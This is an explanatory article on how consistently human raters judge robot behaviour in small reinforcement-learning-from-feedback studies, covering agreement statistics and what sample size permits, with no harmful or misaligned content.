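# Rater inconsistency in small robotics feedback studies and what it implies for large feedback pipelines

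## How do robots learn from human ratings, and what counts as inconsistency?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback teaches a machine by having people, called raters, judge its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a robot tries out actions and receives numerical rewards according to a rule that an engineer wrote beforehand. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Most people can see whether a robot has done either job well, but few could define success as a function of the robot's sensor readings. In the paper's method, a computer works out the rule from raters' judgements. Developers of language models use the same method with much larger groups of raters.

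The method's success depends on the raters' answers, but people sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again. Small user studies in robotics have measured how often this happens.

### The learning loop

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, filmed a robot arm that had to move its gripper to a green button and press it. The arm had five actions (left, right, forward, backward, down), and each sideways or forward move covered about 4 to 5 centimetres.

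This arm starts by acting more or less at random while a computer records each step. A rater watches short clips and judges them. A program then fits a reward model, a function that takes the positions of the gripper and button and the chosen action, and returns a number called the predicted reward. The program adjusts this function until behaviour that raters liked scores higher than behaviour they disliked. The arm then trains by trial and error to collect as much predicted reward as it can. This changes how it moves, so the rater judges new clips and the cycle repeats.

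The reward model saves raters a lot of time. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, clips lasted one or two seconds, raters typically took three to five seconds to answer, and simulated robots learned from as few as 700 answers. Raters saw less than 1% of what the machines did. The reward model scored the rest, so any mistake it had learned from the raters also affected behaviour that no rater had watched.

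### Ways of asking

In a binary rating, a person labels one clip good or bad. In a scalar rating, they give it a number, from 0 to 10 in the study by Yu and colleagues. In a pairwise comparison, they watch two clips and choose the better one, often with extra buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare". Feedback can also take other forms. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) covers six types, and *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, by Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, includes demonstrations and corrections in its classification.

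A scalar rating depends on the rater's private scale. Yu and colleagues point out that the distance from 5 to 7 may feel different from the distance from 3 to 5. In the user study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), raters of simulated robots could pick their own scale, anything from 0–1 to 0–9, so a 1 could be one person's top mark and nearly another's lowest. In a pairwise comparison, the rater judges each clip against the other, which is why comparisons are usually easier to give and less prone to inconsistency, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). But a comparison can carry less information than a rating. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) notes that a forced choice between two clips yields at most one bit. A choice among eleven numbers could in principle carry almost three and a half.

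### From choices to rewards

Comparisons contain no numbers, so the program needs a rule that connects choices with rewards. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It works like Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often the stronger one wins. Here the players are two trajectories (recorded stretches of movement), A and B, and the rater decides the match. If R(A) and R(B) are their total rewards, the probability that the rater picks A is

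P(A over B) = e^(β·R(A)) / [e^(β·R(A)) + e^(β·R(B))]

The coefficient β expresses how reliably the rater picks the better trajectory. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) call it a rationality constant in *B-Pref*, a set of benchmark tasks for this kind of learning. When β is 0, the rater chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that she picks the better trajectory approaches 1.

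Before filming their robot arm, Yu and colleagues partly trained it with a reward rule that gave 0.4 to 0.5 points for a move toward the button, subtracted the same amount for a move away, and gave 10 points for pressing the button. Suppose each move gains or loses 0.45 points, trajectory A contains two moves toward the button, and trajectory B contains one move toward it and one away. Then R(A) is 0.9 and R(B) is 0. With β = 1, the rater picks A with probability 2.46 / (2.46 + 1), or 71%. With β = 3, the probability is 94%.

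A rater who fits this formula perfectly will still sometimes contradict herself. If she sees the same pair twice and answers independently each time, her two answers match with probability 0.71² + 0.29², or 59%, at β = 1, and 88% at β = 3. But the formula predicts frequent inconsistency only on close calls. If A ends with a press of the button (10 points) and B with a jab at the wrong spot (minus 1), the formula at β = 1 predicts one wrong choice in about 60,000, and people make mistakes more often than that. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the question, which caps the probability of a correct choice at 95%. Lee and colleagues also treat plain mistakes separately from β.

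Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded answers most probable. If a rater picks A once and B once, the best fit for that pair on its own is a 50% chance of choosing A, which means equal rewards. But those two answers could come from equally good clips or from a careless rater. The same ambiguity affects the whole data set, because β and the rewards enter the formula only as a product. A careful rater who sees small differences therefore produces the same pattern of choices as a careless rater who sees large ones.

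One solution is to calibrate β. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) gave people a known reward function, asked them to answer according to it, and estimated β from their answers. They also observe that many earlier papers leave β out, which is equivalent to setting it to 1 for everyone. Researchers also usually assume that β stays the same from one question to the next.

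### Self-consistency, agreement and accuracy

"Inconsistent" can mean several things when applied to ratings. Self-consistency is how often one rater gives the same answer when shown the same item again. Agreement between raters is how often different people give the same answer to the same item. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues separate these two in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, and add a third measure, disagreement between raters and the researchers who employ them.

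Accuracy differs from agreement because it requires a goal fixed in advance. In simulation, that goal can be a formula, and a synthetic rater (a program that answers comparisons from the formula) gives the answers that count as correct. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) had 50 people judge each pair of clips of a simulated walking figure. This let the researchers measure both how much the 50 people agreed with one another and how often the majority matched the synthetic rater.

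A rater's self-consistency and accuracy can differ widely. In an invented example, ten clips each show the arm making a single move, six of them sideways or down and four forward or backward. The camera angle makes one rater, Ana, confuse forward with backward, so she judges the same six clips correctly and the same four wrongly both times she sees them. Her self-consistency is 100%, but her accuracy is 60%. Another rater, Ben, reads the depth correctly but hits the wrong button at random one time in ten, which gives him 90% accuracy and an expected self-consistency of only 82% (0.9² + 0.1²).

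A researcher who looked only at self-consistency would keep Ana and dismiss Ben. But asking Ben three times and taking the majority answer raises his accuracy to 97%, while asking Ana again would not correct her errors. A second rater who misread the camera angle the same way would agree with Ana perfectly and make the same four errors.

Self-consistency limits how accurate a rater can be. When somebody calls the same clip good and later bad, one of the two answers must be wrong, so a rater who repeats 80% of her binary ratings can be right at most 90% of the time. Self-consistency doesn't guarantee a useful level of accuracy, though, because the answers she repeats may all be wrong.

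It is tempting to read the reasons for disagreement off the two kinds of consistency together. Abercrombie and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, a study of people who judge texts, propose a two-by-two scheme for this:

| | Raters disagree with each other | Raters agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater is steady | Genuinely different views | Straightforward item |
| Each rater wavers | Ambiguous or difficult item, or poor work | Systematic error, or a shift in values |

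When they tried the scheme on four language tasks, it failed to separate matters of opinion from ambiguous items, and even trained researchers could barely agree on how to classify them. The table is therefore more useful for listing possible causes of inconsistency than for identifying the cause in a particular case.

### Percent agreement, kappa and the repeatability coefficient

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two sets of answers match. The sets can come from two people or from one person on two occasions. Percent agreement includes matches that happen by chance, which are more common when both sets consist mostly of the same answer.

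Kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that anyone could have achieved beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a rater judges 100 clips twice, says "good" 70% of the time in each round, and gives the same answer both times for 80 clips. If her two rounds were unrelated, she would still say "good" twice on 49% of clips (0.7 × 0.7) and "bad" twice on 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so chance agreement is 58%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which means her 80% agreement is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

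The same 80% agreement is much worse if the rater says "good" 90% of the time, because chance agreement is then 82% and kappa is slightly below zero. Of 100 clips, 80 get "good" twice, 20 get one verdict of each kind, and none get "bad" twice, so her "bad" verdicts carry no repeatable information.

McHugh, in a guide to rater reliability for health researchers, notes that kappa can measure either a rater's self-consistency or agreement between raters. A kappa of 0.52 is moderate on the scale suggested by Jacob Cohen, who invented the statistic, but McHugh would put little trust in anything below 0.60. She also warns that the correction for chance assumes that raters guess on every item, which real raters seldom do, so she advises reporting percent agreement alongside kappa. Small samples also make kappa imprecise. For the rater with a kappa of 0.52, 100 repeated clips give a 95% confidence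 interval of about 0.34 to 0.71. With 30 clips, the minimum McHugh recommends, the interval is too wide to rule out much, at about 0.18 to 0.86.

Percent agreement gives the percentage of the data that is correct only if matching answers are right, and Ana's matching answers were wrong. In her guide, McHugh treats the two percentages as the same, which can mislead readers.

Scalar ratings need different treatment, because ordinary kappa penalizes a 7 followed by an 8 as much as a 0 followed by a 10. Yu and colleagues also counted two ratings as matching if they were within one or two points of each other. This is sensible, but it makes chance matches more likely. Someone picking whole numbers at random from 0 to 10 would give the same rating twice 9% of the time, two ratings within one point of each other 26% of the time, and two within two points 40% of the time.

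The repeatability coefficient measures consistency without requiring a definition of a match. It is 1.96 times the standard deviation of the differences between the two ratings of each item. About 95% of repeat differences should be no larger than the coefficient in either direction, provided the differences follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution around zero. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points on the 0–10 scale, the coefficient is 2.9. When this rater gives one clip a 5 and another a 7, she could have produced the same gap by rating a single clip twice.

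Vaz, Falkmer and colleagues (2013), in *The Case for Using the Repeatability Coefficient When Calculating Test–Retest Reliability*, start from the scatter of a single measurement instead and multiply it by 2.77 to get the repeatability coefficient. The multiplier is 1.96 times the square root of 2, since both measurements in a pair contribute noise. They favour the coefficient because it is in the same units as the measurement. In their study, 84 schoolboys filled in an assertiveness questionnaire twice, four weeks apart, and the coefficient was 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 20. A boy's score would therefore have to change by more than 4.2 points for anyone to be confident that he had changed. They know of no formula for deciding whether 4.2 is a lot, and leave that to judgement.

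The version with 1.96 assumes no overall shift between the two occasions, as *The Movement Imagery Questionnaire-Revised, Second Edition (MIQ-RS)*, a study of a questionnaire for stroke patients, states explicitly. If a rater becomes one point more generous on every clip, the standard deviation of the differences stays the same, so this version does not detect the change. Such a lasting change in a rater's standards is called drift, and researchers also have to report the average difference to detect it.

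### Why robots make a good test

Vaz and colleagues explain that to measure self-consistency, the thing being judged must stay the same and the person must not simply remember the earlier answer. Robotics studies can come unusually close to meeting both conditions. Because a live robot arm never repeats a movement exactly, researchers can show people the same recording again. They can also return a powered leg brace to an earlier setting without telling the wearer.

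Yu and colleagues showed each rater 200 three-second clips without telling them that the second 100 were identical to the first. They had already tried the clips on three robotics experts from a laboratory, and when asked, none of the three had noticed the repetition. Three people is a small sample, but experts seem more likely to notice than the paid online workers who did the rating.

A distinctive sentence is easier to recognise than one three-second gripper movement among two hundred. Abercrombie and colleagues waited two weeks before showing their raters the same texts again. A gap that long gives opinions time to change and raters time to lose interest, and 16 of the 30 who began finished. The raters of the robot arm completed both rounds in a single sitting of about half an hour.

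## How many people take part, and do the studies measure consistency at all?

Robotics studies of human feedback usually involve fewer than 20 raters, according to a 2023 review by Kaufmann and colleagues of how researchers collect feedback from real people. They cite three papers from 2017 to 2020 in support. They also noticed that many papers don't say who the raters were.

Who does the rating varies a lot among the papers that report it. Christiano and colleagues judged the clips for one task themselves and hired contractors for others, while another team recruited university students who knew nothing about machine learning. Contractors have to work out from instructions what the robot should be doing, which the person who designed the task already knows. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an experiment on language tasks by Ziegler and colleagues, in which paid freelancers agreed with the researchers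 on 38% of sentiment judgements and 46% of summaries. On a small subset of the tasks, the researchers agreed with one another only 60% of the time.

The reviewers knew of no study that had tried to measure fatigue in reinforcement learning, although several papers mentioned it as a concern. Survey researchers had measured it and found that people respond quite differently late in a long task. The reviewers found similar gaps for distraction, motivation and response habits. They wrote one sentence on self-consistency, acknowledging that a rater may answer the same question differently depending on context, and gave no figure.

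One of those habits, straightlining, shows why a consistency test needs careful design. A rater who straightlines presses the same button whatever is on the screen. If she always presses "left" and sees the same pairs of clips in the same positions a week later, her self-consistency is 100%. If the experimenter swaps the positions the second time, it is 0%, because she picks the other clip in every pair.

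### Nine experiments from 2019 to 2026

Five more recent or overlapping papers help show whether practice has changed. Two concern exoskeletons, powered frames that a person wears. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) looked for the most comfortable way of walking in a pair of robotic legs. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (Baek, Park and Kim, 2026) varied the strength and timing of the help a device gave at the ankle or elbow.

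In the other three, people watched a robot or looked at a picture of its path. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) compared ways of choosing which questions to ask. Part of this work had appeared earlier in one of the three papers that the reviewers cite. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) used comparisons to correct a rough initial reward function. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that rearranges the robot's surroundings to make each comparison more informative.

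The table lists their user experiments. The last two columns go by the papers' main texts.

| Experiment | Raters | Judgements per rater | Same item repeated? | Self-consistency figure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker and colleagues, 2019: step length | 3 | Up to 19 comparisons | Not as a test | No |
| Tucker and colleagues, 2019: two pairs of gait features | 1 | Up to 19 comparisons per pair | None reported | No |
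| Bıyık and colleagues, 2020: real arm, comparisons plus a demonstration | 15 | 15 comparisons | None reported | No |
| Bıyık and colleagues, 2020: simulated driving and tossing | 15 | 30 comparisons per task | None reported | No |
| Bıyık and colleagues, 2020: real arm, two ways of choosing questions | 12 | 30 comparisons | None reported | No |
| Cao and colleagues, 2025: simulated arm opening a window | 5 | Not stated (budget of 400 comparisons) | None reported | No |
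| Tung and colleagues, 2026: carrying a cup, delivering food | 25 | 6 comparisons per task | None reported | No |
| Baek and colleagues, 2026: ankle | 6 | 303 ratings, 300 comparisons | No | No |
| Baek and colleagues, 2026: elbow | 6 | 130 ratings, 125 comparisons | One setting, twice per condition | No |

Three people took part in both the ankle and the elbow experiment, so those two rows cover nine adults. Only one experiment has more than 20 raters, and each of them answered very few questions. The five papers are examples, not a systematic sample, so they can't show how common such small experiments are in the field. They do show that experiments with five or six raters were still appearing in 2025 and 2026. Descriptions of the raters also remain uneven. Tung and colleagues report their participants' ages, gender and place of recruitment, while Cao and colleagues mention only "five volunteers".

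None of the nine experiments measured whether people grew tired of judging. Tung and colleagues tried to prevent fatigue by limiting the number of methods they compared. To tire the arm, participants in the elbow experiment did 0, 15 or 30 unassisted curls before testing, but the researchers didn't measure how tired the arm got. They also tested the fresh arm first and the most exercised arm last, so they couldn't separate the effect of exercise from the effect of having already answered many questions.

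Some items did come up twice. Tucker and colleagues offered 15 step lengths and ran 20 trials per person, so at least five trials reused a step length the person had already tried. In the elbow experiment, the first setting returned at the end of each of the five conditions so that every setting would be in two comparisons. Six people therefore produced 30 pairs of ratings of identical settings. The main text doesn't report how many pairs matched. They would be an imperfect test of consistency anyway, because the wearer had done at least 25 more curls with a weight by the second rating.

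Planned repeats are probably so rare because each answer takes time and effort, and repeating a question seems wasteful. In one of the experiments by Bıyık and colleagues, the computer took about 45 seconds to prepare each comparison, and several participants complained about the wait. The program that chose settings for the ankle device was designed to skip any that the wearer had already tried at the same walking speed, so six people gave 3,618 final judgements without repeating a setting at any one speed.

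Repeating ten of the 101 settings at each speed would have lengthened that experiment by about a tenth, but ten repeats would have been a much bigger burden for the participants who compared only six pairs per task.

### How a design can hide inconsistency

An experiment can also remove inconsistency before anyone counts it. In the exoskeleton experiments by Baek and colleagues, the wearer tried a setting, rated it unacceptable, ambiguous or acceptable, and then compared it with the previous one. Her answers conflicted if, for example, she rated the previous setting acceptable and the new one ambiguous but said she preferred the new one. She then had to repeat the new rating and the comparison until her answers no longer conflicted, and the researchers modelled only her final answers.

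Having participants answer again makes practical sense if the aim is to find a comfortable setting, because it catches slips. But it also removes the data that would show how often people contradict themselves. The number of times participants had to answer again would have been a rough measure of inconsistency, but the main text doesn't report it.

The protocol can turn one error into two, because participants could change only their current answers. Suppose a wearer mistakenly rated the previous setting acceptable, and her answers about the new setting conflict with that rating. She can resolve the conflict only by rating the new setting higher than she meant to or by giving up a preference she really holds. Her final answers look coherent, but both the earlier rating and the changed answer are wrong. The check also applies only to neighbouring trials, so someone who accepts a setting early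 on and rejects a nearly identical one fifty trials later may never trigger it.

The filtered answers also made the model's test easier. Baek and colleagues tested their model on comparisons it hadn't learned from, but those comparisons had gone through the same check. People's first answers would probably have been harder to predict.

The screen display in the window-opening experiment by Cao and colleagues is a problem for measuring consistency. Volunteers saw two animations side by side, with the total reward each clip had earned under the task's true reward function shown above it, and pressed an arrow key to choose one. The researchers asked them to avoid ties and offered the numbers as a reference for pairs they couldn't decide on. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people should contradict themselves most on close pairs, but here they could settle a close pair by reading numbers that would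 be the same the next time they saw it.

Suppose a volunteer can't tell the clips apart in 30 of 100 pairs and always gives the same answers on the other 70. If she guesses on the 30, her answers in a second round will match the first on about 15 of them, so her self-consistency will be about 85%. If she follows the numbers on those 30 instead, it will be 100%, even though she can't tell the clips apart any better.

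Cao and colleagues argue that the numbers didn't make people simply follow the reward function. They give an example pair in which most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy. This is decent evidence that people overrode the numbers when they had an opinion, but it doesn't show how they chose when they had none.

The volunteers' error rate matters for this method, too. In a separate button-pressing test, the researchers used a synthetic rater that gave wrong answers at a fixed rate. One version of their method reached 98.8% success when 10% of the answers were wrong, but 46.0% when 15% were wrong. It is unknown whether the five volunteers' error rate was closer to 10% or 15%.

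Other researchers steered their participants more gently. Before two of their three user studies, Bıyık and colleagues had people rank the features of the task in plain language, to encourage consistent answers. Tung and colleagues told participants to prefer that the robot keep the cup away from electronics and stay off asphalt roads. People following instructions don't have to form their own preferences, so they have one less reason to answer inconsistently than the owner of a real robot would.

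Because the goal was fixed in advance, Tung and colleagues could check the result by comparing the reward function the computer learned with the one they had intended. On the cup task, the median correlation was 0.97 when their own program chose the questions and 0.51 with one of the older methods. The same people answered under both methods, so most of that gap presumably came from the questions. A low correlation therefore doesn't mean a rater was inconsistent.

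The closest thing to a consistency measure in these papers comes from Bıyık and colleagues, who asked participants after each comparison whether they could tell the options apart. Participants had to choose a clip either way, so a choice followed by a "no" was probably a guess. The "no" answers identify comparisons where repeat choices would be likely to differ, but they don't measure how often they would.

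### What small numbers allow

Suppose a rater's true, long-run self-consistency is 80%. An experimenter repeats n items and counts the matches. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured percentage and the true one, is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the true self-consistency. With ten repeats, this is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10), or about 13 percentage points. The rater has an 11% chance of matching all ten answers and looking flawless. She has a 12% chance of matching six or fewer, which is hard to tell from coin-flipping if each question has two possible answers. With 100 repeats, the number that Yu and colleagues collected from each rater of their robot arm, the standard error falls to 4 points.

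Measured consistency also depends on which items the experimenter repeats. The same person will look much more reliable on obvious pairs than on close calls. Consistency is even harder to interpret when a program chooses its own questions, because the mix of easy and hard pairs can change as the robot learns.

People also differ from one another, and three people are too few to show by how much. Three were enough, however, for the step-length experiment by Tucker and colleagues to show that the answers carried information and that the method worked on real people. After 20 trials, each person walked with three more step lengths, which the computer had predicted they would find best, middling and worst. They ranked the three without knowing which was which, and all three people's rankings matched the predictions. A person ranking at random would match one time in six, so all three would match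 by luck only once in 216 attempts.

But success with all three participants doesn't establish how often the method works. If it worked for only half of all people, it would still succeed with all three one time in eight. The test was also easy, because it used settings that the computer predicted would differ widely in comfort. A participant who often contradicted herself when comparing similarly comfortable settings could still have passed.

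More repeats can't make up for having so few people. Suppose that average self-consistency is 80%, that individuals typically differ from the average by 10 points (the standard deviation), and that a researcher can afford 300 repeats in total. For N people with n repeats each, the standard error of the average is

√([0.1² + (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.1²) / n] / N)

The first term inside the square brackets comes from differences between people. The second comes from chance in each person's repeats, and it is the only one that shrinks as n grows.

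| People | Repeats each | Standard error of the average | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 6.2 points | ±27 points |
| 15 | 20 | 3.4 points | ±7 points |
| 30 | 10 | 2.9 points | ±6 points |

The interval for three people is so wide because the researcher doesn't know in advance how much people differ and has to estimate it from the same three people. An average of 80%, give or take 27 points, rules out very little. Even with unlimited repeats, the standard error would be 5.8 points.

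Many repeats per person are still useful for questions about individuals. If one rater gives the same answer on 95 of 100 repeated clips and another does so on 70, the gap is about five standard errors, so the two almost certainly differ in consistency. With ten repeats each, the same gap in rates would be about one and a half standard errors and could easily be due to chance. One rater who contradicts herself on 20 of 100 repeated clips also disproves the assumption that raters always give the same answer to the same question.

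When a device adapts to one wearer, the wearer's own consistency matters more than the average. A hundred repeats would measure it with a standard error of about 4 points. In the example above, the average across all people, even if measured perfectly, would typically differ from the wearer's own consistency by about 10 points.

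## How often do people contradict themselves when they watch a robot?

In three experiments, people watched recordings of robots and later judged some of the same recordings again. Paid online workers repeated about three-quarters of their good-or-bad verdicts on single moves. People who compared pairs of videos repeated eight or nine out of ten choices, depending on what else was on the screen. Four people who scored robots moving through crowded rooms were the most consistent.

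### What the repeats found

Yu and colleagues recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each person watched 100 clips of the button-pressing arm, taken from six attempts at the task, three successful and three failed. The clips played in their original order, so each one showed the arm's next move. After each clip, 45 of the people pressed "good" or "bad" and the other 45 chose a number from 0 to 10. Everyone then judged all 100 clips again.

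Workers who gave binary ratings repeated 76.3% of them on average, which caps their average accuracy at 88%. Workers who gave scalar ratings repeated the exact number only 25.2% of the time, but came within one point of it 58.2% of the time and within two points 77.7% of the time. Yu and colleagues found no significant difference between the 77.7% and the 76.3% for binary ratings, and concluded that the gap in consistency disappears if small mismatches count as agreement.

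But chance matches are especially common among people who use only part of the scale. If someone picks at random among 5, 6, 7 and 8 each time, their second answer will be within two points of their first 88% of the time, so some of the 77.7% may come from such people.

In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) had 42 people compare videos of a simulated robot arm that picks up a can and puts it in a bin. Each person judged 105 different pairs and saw ten of them a second time, scattered through the session. The researchers didn't tell anyone how many repeats there were. Half the participants used a plain screen with two videos side by side, and they gave the same answer on 79% of the repeats. The other half used FARPLS, an interface the researchers had designed to make comparing easier, and they gave the same answer on 89%.

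In the third experiment, from *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (Bachiller, Rodriguez-Criado and colleagues, 2021), six raters watched four-second scenes of a simulated robot driving through a room with people and furniture. They gave each scene two scores from 0 to 100, one for how well the robot avoided disturbing people and one for how efficiently it headed for its goal without disturbing them. The researchers checked the consistency of four raters, each of whom scored 200 duplicates.

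They report a weighted kappa, which treats a near miss as less serious than a large jump. In the linear version that they used,

weighted kappa = 1 − (average gap between the two scores / average gap if the two rounds were unrelated)

The four raters' self-agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.81 to 0.88 on the disturbance question and from 0.71 to 0.76 on the efficiency question.

Kappa also allows a rough comparison of all three experiments. The table's values for the first two are estimates, which assume that raters chose "good" and "bad", or left and right, equally often and spread their scalar ratings evenly from 0 to 10.

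| Experiment | Raters | Time before the repeat | Repeats per rater | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, binary | 45 | 100 clips, about 15 minutes | 100 | 76.3% | About 0.53 |
| Yu and colleagues, 0–10 | 45 | 100 clips, about 15 minutes | 100 | 25.2% | At most 0.62 (weighted) |
| Lyu and colleagues, plain screen | 21 | About 30 pairs, 6 minutes on average | 10 | 79% | About 0.58 |
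| Lyu and colleagues, FARPLS | 21 | About 30 pairs, 8 minutes on average | 10 | 89% | About 0.78 |
| Bachiller and colleagues, disturbance | 4 | Not stated | 200 | Not stated | 0.81–0.88 (weighted) |
| Bachiller and colleagues, efficiency | 4 | Not stated | 200 | Not stated | 0.71–0.76 (weighted) |

On this common scale, the online workers' binary ratings and the plain-screen comparisons look about equally consistent. The navigation scores are clearly more consistent than the 0-to-10 ratings of the arm, although in both cases people gave a short clip a numerical score.

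### Why the navigation scores were steadier

Part of the explanation is that weighted kappa compares a rater's inconsistency with the spread of her scores, so it rises when the scenes differ a lot. Suppose her two scores for a scene differ by 5 points on average. If her scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, two unrelated scores would differ by about 33 points on average, and kappa is 0.85. If her scores all fall between 60 and 80, unrelated scores would differ by only about 7 points, and the same 5-point difference gives a kappa of about 0.25.

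Bachiller and colleagues had deliberately collected a wide range of behaviour. A learned controller drove the robot in some scenes and often behaved oddly in situations it hadn't met in training. A person with a joystick added manoeuvres the controller rarely produced, such as stopping to let someone pass. The arm's clips all showed either a movement of a few centimetres or a press.

The navigation raters also had more help in scoring consistently. Their scale had a label every 20 points, from "unacceptable" at 0 through "acceptable" at 40 to "perfect" at 100, and they could replay a scene as often as they liked. They also had written guidelines, for instance that a robot is more disturbing the closer it comes to people, that a small crowded room excuses this, and that hitting a wall or an object scores 0. A rater who applies the collision rule will give a collision the same score every time,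 whatever she thinks of the robot. The guidelines still left room for judgment, because the researchers asked raters to feel free to express their own opinions.

The raters may have mattered as much as the rules. The six of them scored 13,406 scenes, an average of more than 2,200 each. People who stick with a task for that long are probably more committed than someone doing a half-hour job for a fixed fee, and they get far more practice.

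The full results include agreement between raters. In each cell, the first number is for the disturbance question and the second for the efficiency question. The diagonal shows how consistent each rater was with herself.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.83 / 0.74 | 0.75 / 0.68 | 0.80 / 0.72 | 0.56 / 0.57 |
| Rater 2 | | 0.88 / 0.71 | 0.85 / 0.74 | 0.63 / 0.63 |
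| Rater 3 | | | 0.88 / 0.76 | 0.62 / 0.64 |
| Rater 4 | | | | 0.81 / 0.73 |

Average self-consistency falls from 0.85 on the disturbance question to about 0.74 on the efficiency question, while average agreement between raters falls only from 0.70 to 0.66. Bachiller and colleagues suggest that the efficiency scores are less consistent because people may have very different ideas about how a robot should reach its goal. That would explain disagreement between raters, but not the larger drop in self-consistency. A more likely reason is that raters have to cover both speed and disturbance in a single efficiency score. When a robot takes a quick route that passes close to someone, a rater has to weigh one against the other, and may weigh them differently the second time.

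### What made the FARPLS group more consistent?

Before designing their interface, Lyu and colleagues watched 12 other people compare videos and interviewed them. One participant thought knocking a can over was among the worst things the robot could do, but he changed his priorities after seeing it pick up a fallen can. If he had seen one of his earlier pairs again, he might well have reversed his answer without being careless. Another participant missed a small collision between the can and the table.

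FARPLS differed from the plain screen in several ways at once. Raters could use buttons to jump to key moments such as collisions, the pick-up and the release. Charts showed how each video stood out from the rest, for example in path length or power use. The program chose the order of the pairs and began with those whose videos differed clearly. After each repeat, the rater saw a message praising her for being careful if her answers matched, or suggesting a break if they didn't.

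Any of these could have produced the 10-point gain, and they wouldn't all mean the same thing. The charts could have helped people notice more, but people could also have used them to settle close calls. One participant said that he fell back on features such as power use when his main criteria couldn't separate two videos. The chart would look the same the next time the pair came up, as would the reward totals that Cao and colleagues displayed above their clips.

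The order of the pairs could have raised the score even if the raters' judgment was no better. The computer drew each repeat at random from the pairs the rater had already seen, so early pairs were more likely to be repeated. The first 15 pairs were 14% of the total, but on average they would supply about 35% of the repeats. In the FARPLS group, some of those early pairs were chosen to look different, which presumably made them easier to judge the same way twice.

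The messages may have made people more careful because they knew that somebody was checking. People also spent longer with FARPLS, an average of 31 minutes compared with 22.5, though Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the extra information on the screen. They acknowledge that they haven't assessed how much each part of their method for ordering pairs contributes, and suggest testing the parts separately.

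The size of the gain is uncertain too. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005), but a rough 95% interval based on the two groups' averages and standard deviations runs from about zero to 20 points. Ten repeats per person are also too few to measure an individual's consistency well. In the plain-screen group, people's scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, and chance alone would produce about 13 if everyone were equally consistent.

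Confidence didn't differ significantly between the two groups, averaging 4.8 on a 7-point scale with the plain screen and 5.3 with FARPLS. Yet in the plain-screen group, 14 of the 21 people hadn't considered contact force and 8 hadn't considered the angle of the can or gripper. Lyu and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence and cite the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of the least able people to overrate themselves most.

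Their evidence for that is weak. The group averages differ in the direction that well-calibrated raters would produce, and with 21 people per group, the true difference could easily be a full point. To show a Dunning-Kruger effect, they would have to compare each person's confidence with her own consistency instead of relying on group averages. The numbers do support a more modest warning that raters who contradict themselves on a fifth of repeats can still feel fairly confident.

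### Differences between raters

Yu and colleagues compared every worker with the 44 others who gave the same type of rating. On average, a worker's ratings differed significantly from those of 58.1% of the others when the ratings were binary and 84.4% when they were scalar.

The statistical test behind these percentages compares each worker's overall mix of answers and ignores which clip each answer belongs to, so the percentages don't measure agreement about particular clips. If one worker called the first 50 clips good and the rest bad, and another did the reverse, the test would find no difference between them, although they disagreed on every clip. It would find a difference between two workers who ranked the clips identically if one scored every clip two points higher. The result mostly shows that people use the scale differently, which is a good reason not to pool raw scores from several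 raters.

Ratings can also differ because people are judging different things. In a later experiment, reported in *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024), Yu, Fang and colleagues showed online workers a robot making tea. In one recording, the robot dropped the cup at the start and then carried on. Workers who scored how well the robot was doing gave its last step an average of 91 out of 100, presumably because the final movement looked fine. Workers who estimated how much of the task was complete gave it 23. The quality scores also varied more from person to person, with a standard deviation that averaged 28 points over the whole recording, compared with 16 for the completion estimates.

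In the navigation experiment, rater 4 repeated her own disturbance scores almost as consistently (0.81) as the other three raters repeated theirs, but her agreement with them was only 0.56 to 0.63. Rating more carefully wouldn't close that gap. Raters 2 and 3, by contrast, agreed with each other on the disturbance question (0.85) more closely than rater 1 agreed with herself (0.83).

Recent robotics papers often report agreement between raters without testing self-consistency, and the figures depend heavily on the question:

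| Paper | Question | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|
| *PROVE* | Did the robot complete the task? | 95.4% of 1,000 recordings |
| *R2S-Eval* | Which of two robots performed better? | All three raters agreed on 78.5% and 80% of pairs in two sets |
| *Eval-Actions* | How good was this attempt, from 1 to 10? | Reliability of a single expert's score 0.88 |
| *RoboGaze* | Does this clip contain a failure? | Kappa 0.77 for clips up to 15 seconds, 0.63 for clips over 80 seconds |

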